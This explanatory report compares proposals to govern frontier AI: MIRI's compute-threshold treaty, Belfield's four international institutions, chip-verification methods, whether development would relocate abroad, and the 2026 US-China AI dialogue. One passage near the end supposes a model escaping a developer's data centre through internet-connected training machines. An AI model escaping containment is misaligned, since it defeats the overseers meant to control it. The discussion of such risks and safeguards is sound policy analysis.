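Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, think that superintelligence could plausibly cause human extinction. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI. The rules for a new training run would depend on its size.

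| Total training compute | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The coalition must approve and monitor the run |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are very low. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two near-frontier models from 2025, used about four and five times the maximum training compute. Alder's run would use 300 times the maximum. The draft therefore bans all frontier runs, so nobody has a veto over them, and it requires prior approval for much smaller runs.

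To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen chips, each rated at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only a week to reach 10²². The chip limit is therefore a good safeguard against prohibited runs but a weak one against small unapproved runs.

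An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would adjust the limits. If training efficiency improved threefold each year, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three to give the same assurance. The coalition would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

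For this reason, the draft would also restrict research into more capable general AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that a government could abuse the power to track researchers. They accept the risk because they think an uncontrolled race would concentrate power even more, but a reader who considers extinction unlikely has little reason to agree.

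The coalition would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions against countries that broke the rules, and could then use other means to disrupt their projects. These measures would be more effective against a small country than against the United States or China. If either of those two openly left the agreement, it would still have its chips and could resume large runs quickly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They also acknowledge that destroying the chips would give other countries much more time to respond, but they chose to keep the chips so that people could continue to use current AI.

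### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield's plan would let frontier training continue under supervision. It consists of four institutions, which governments could build gradually:

- National regulators would require a risk assessment before each frontier run and might later require their approval.
- An International AI Agency would develop common standards and check whether companies and data centres met them. Belfield models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency.
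- A Secure Chips Agreement would stop its members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that did not meet those standards.
- The United States and its allies would form a partnership with companies to carry out frontier runs at highly secure sites.

Under this plan, a national regulator would refuse a run, and the international agency would check that the regulator was doing its job. The main sanction would be the loss of chips. If a country became a "compute haven" with weak rules, the chip-producing countries could stop supplying it. Few governments would have to cooperate, because the essential companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

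| | MIRI draft | Belfield's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Halt progress towards superintelligence | Make frontier development safer |
| Runs needing approval | From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, with a ban above | Frontier runs, which in 2024 meant about 10²⁶ FLOP |
| China's role | Founding member | Probably outside the agency |
| Main pressure on other countries | Sanctions and, if necessary, stronger measures | Loss of access to advanced chips |

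Belfield's sanction is easier to use, since the United States already controls chip exports, but it is slow because a country can finish a run on the chips it has. The threat also encourages countries to smuggle chips or develop their own. Belfield recognises these problems, and expects countries without access to resent the arrangement. He assumes that frontier training will continue to need huge, concentrated data centres. If developers could train equally good models with far less compute, or spread a run over many sites, his plan would be much less useful.

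Belfield's proposal built on American rules for reporting large training runs and data centres, but those rules ended when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in 2025. Congress would have to restore that reporting before an international agency could rely on it. The agency would also need time to establish inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, but governments did not settle its model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s.

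### Which verification methods exist

The methods governments can use now are mostly good at finding large data centres. Showing what the chips inside are doing is harder, and most technical methods for it are still proposals or early prototypes.

| Method | What it can show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences and sales records | Who bought the chips | In use, but incomplete |
| Satellite images, power use and intelligence | Where large data centres are | Available now |
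| On-site inspection and interviews | Whether a site matches its owner's declaration | Established for nuclear sites, but not for AI training |
| International chip registry | Who holds each chip | Proposed |
| Remote location check | Whether a chip is roughly where it should be | Early stage |
| Remote check of chip use | Whether chips may be working on an undeclared run | Early stage |
| Remote permission | Whether a chip may keep working | Proposed |

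A remote location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a coded message. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the sender. Belfield says reply times from a chip in Europe and one in China would differ by a few microseconds, but the difference would be tens of milliseconds, which is much easier to measure.

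Remote permission would go further by making a chip slow down or stop unless it regularly received a signed certificate. A board could then stop a run by withholding the certificate. Unlike the kill switches in MacAskill's Intelsat proposal, this would work without anyone at the data centre. But it would give enormous power to whoever issued the certificates, and countries that bought the chips might refuse to depend on a foreign government for permission to use them.

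All the remote methods depend on chips that their owners cannot easily tamper with. Scher and colleagues therefore think inspectors must know where the chips are and, at first, have continuous physical access to them. Even then, a record of how hard a chip worked may not reveal what the work was for, because generating a model's many attempts during reinforcement learning can look much like serving customers.

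*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that rules can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This is already plausible inside one country, where inspectors can enter buildings and question staff. Between rival countries, it would require more access than either the United States or China has offered.

### Whether development would only move elsewhere

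Opponents of a national veto argue that it would only move dangerous development to another country. An American company might move its run abroad, or a foreign company might build the same model.

Congress could largely prevent American companies from moving runs abroad by applying the veto to every American developer, wherever it trains. A law that covered only data centres in the United States would miss those runs. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, companies now need licences to ship these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt. Alder could therefore send its chips to Malaysia more easily than a foreign competitor.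 Congress could make the exemption depend on obeying the Board, and Alder would lose it anyway if it moved its headquarters out of the country.

A foreign competitor is a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations as saying that the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up.

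China's position in chips is weaker. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it could buy under licence, while it developed its own, and that it was "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent was defending the administration's policy, so his estimate should be treated with some caution. A lag of many years in chips is compatible with a six-month gap between models, because Chinese developers can use foreign chips and improve their methods. Washington had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese customers, almost nine times the number in Alder's run. Many customers would share them, and China may not buy them all, but a shortage of hardware would not necessarily prevent a Chinese run the size of Alder's.

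The American lead may also change. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump suggested in November that the United States could sell China Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best.

If the lead is six months, a 14-day hold uses up about 8% of it and a 60-day hold about a third. A company can tolerate occasional two-week holds. If the Board permanently refused a run because the model's abilities were too dangerous, a Chinese developer might build a similar model half a year later, and the United States would have gained only time to prepare. That time could still be valuable, for example to repair vulnerable computer networks.

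Foreign competition is a much weaker objection to a national veto when the danger comes from a fault at one company. If Alder's training machines can reach the internet, stopping the run prevents the model from escaping Alder's data centre, whatever Chinese companies do. A national veto over security and containment is therefore worth having even without a treaty. A veto meant to stop anyone from developing a dangerous ability requires other countries to cooperate, and an agreement between the United States and China alone might not last. Scher and colleagues expect that, without global enforcement, developers elsewhere would catch up within a couple of years.

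### The dialogue between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's name for the dialogue, "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

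Neither government has proposed limits on training. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary based partly on conversations with people close to the talks, listed three likely subjects for the next round: a common classification of risks, rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, and a wider role for other countries. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

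Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI launch major military operations on its own. The agreement doesn't cover training runs, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

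Officials scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether that meeting took place or what it produced. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

The incident channel could still help build the trust that a stronger agreement would need. Scher and colleagues would also start with such measures and add limits on training later. But Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to share. The companies' reports would also give a national board evidence about a developer's containment before its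 next run.
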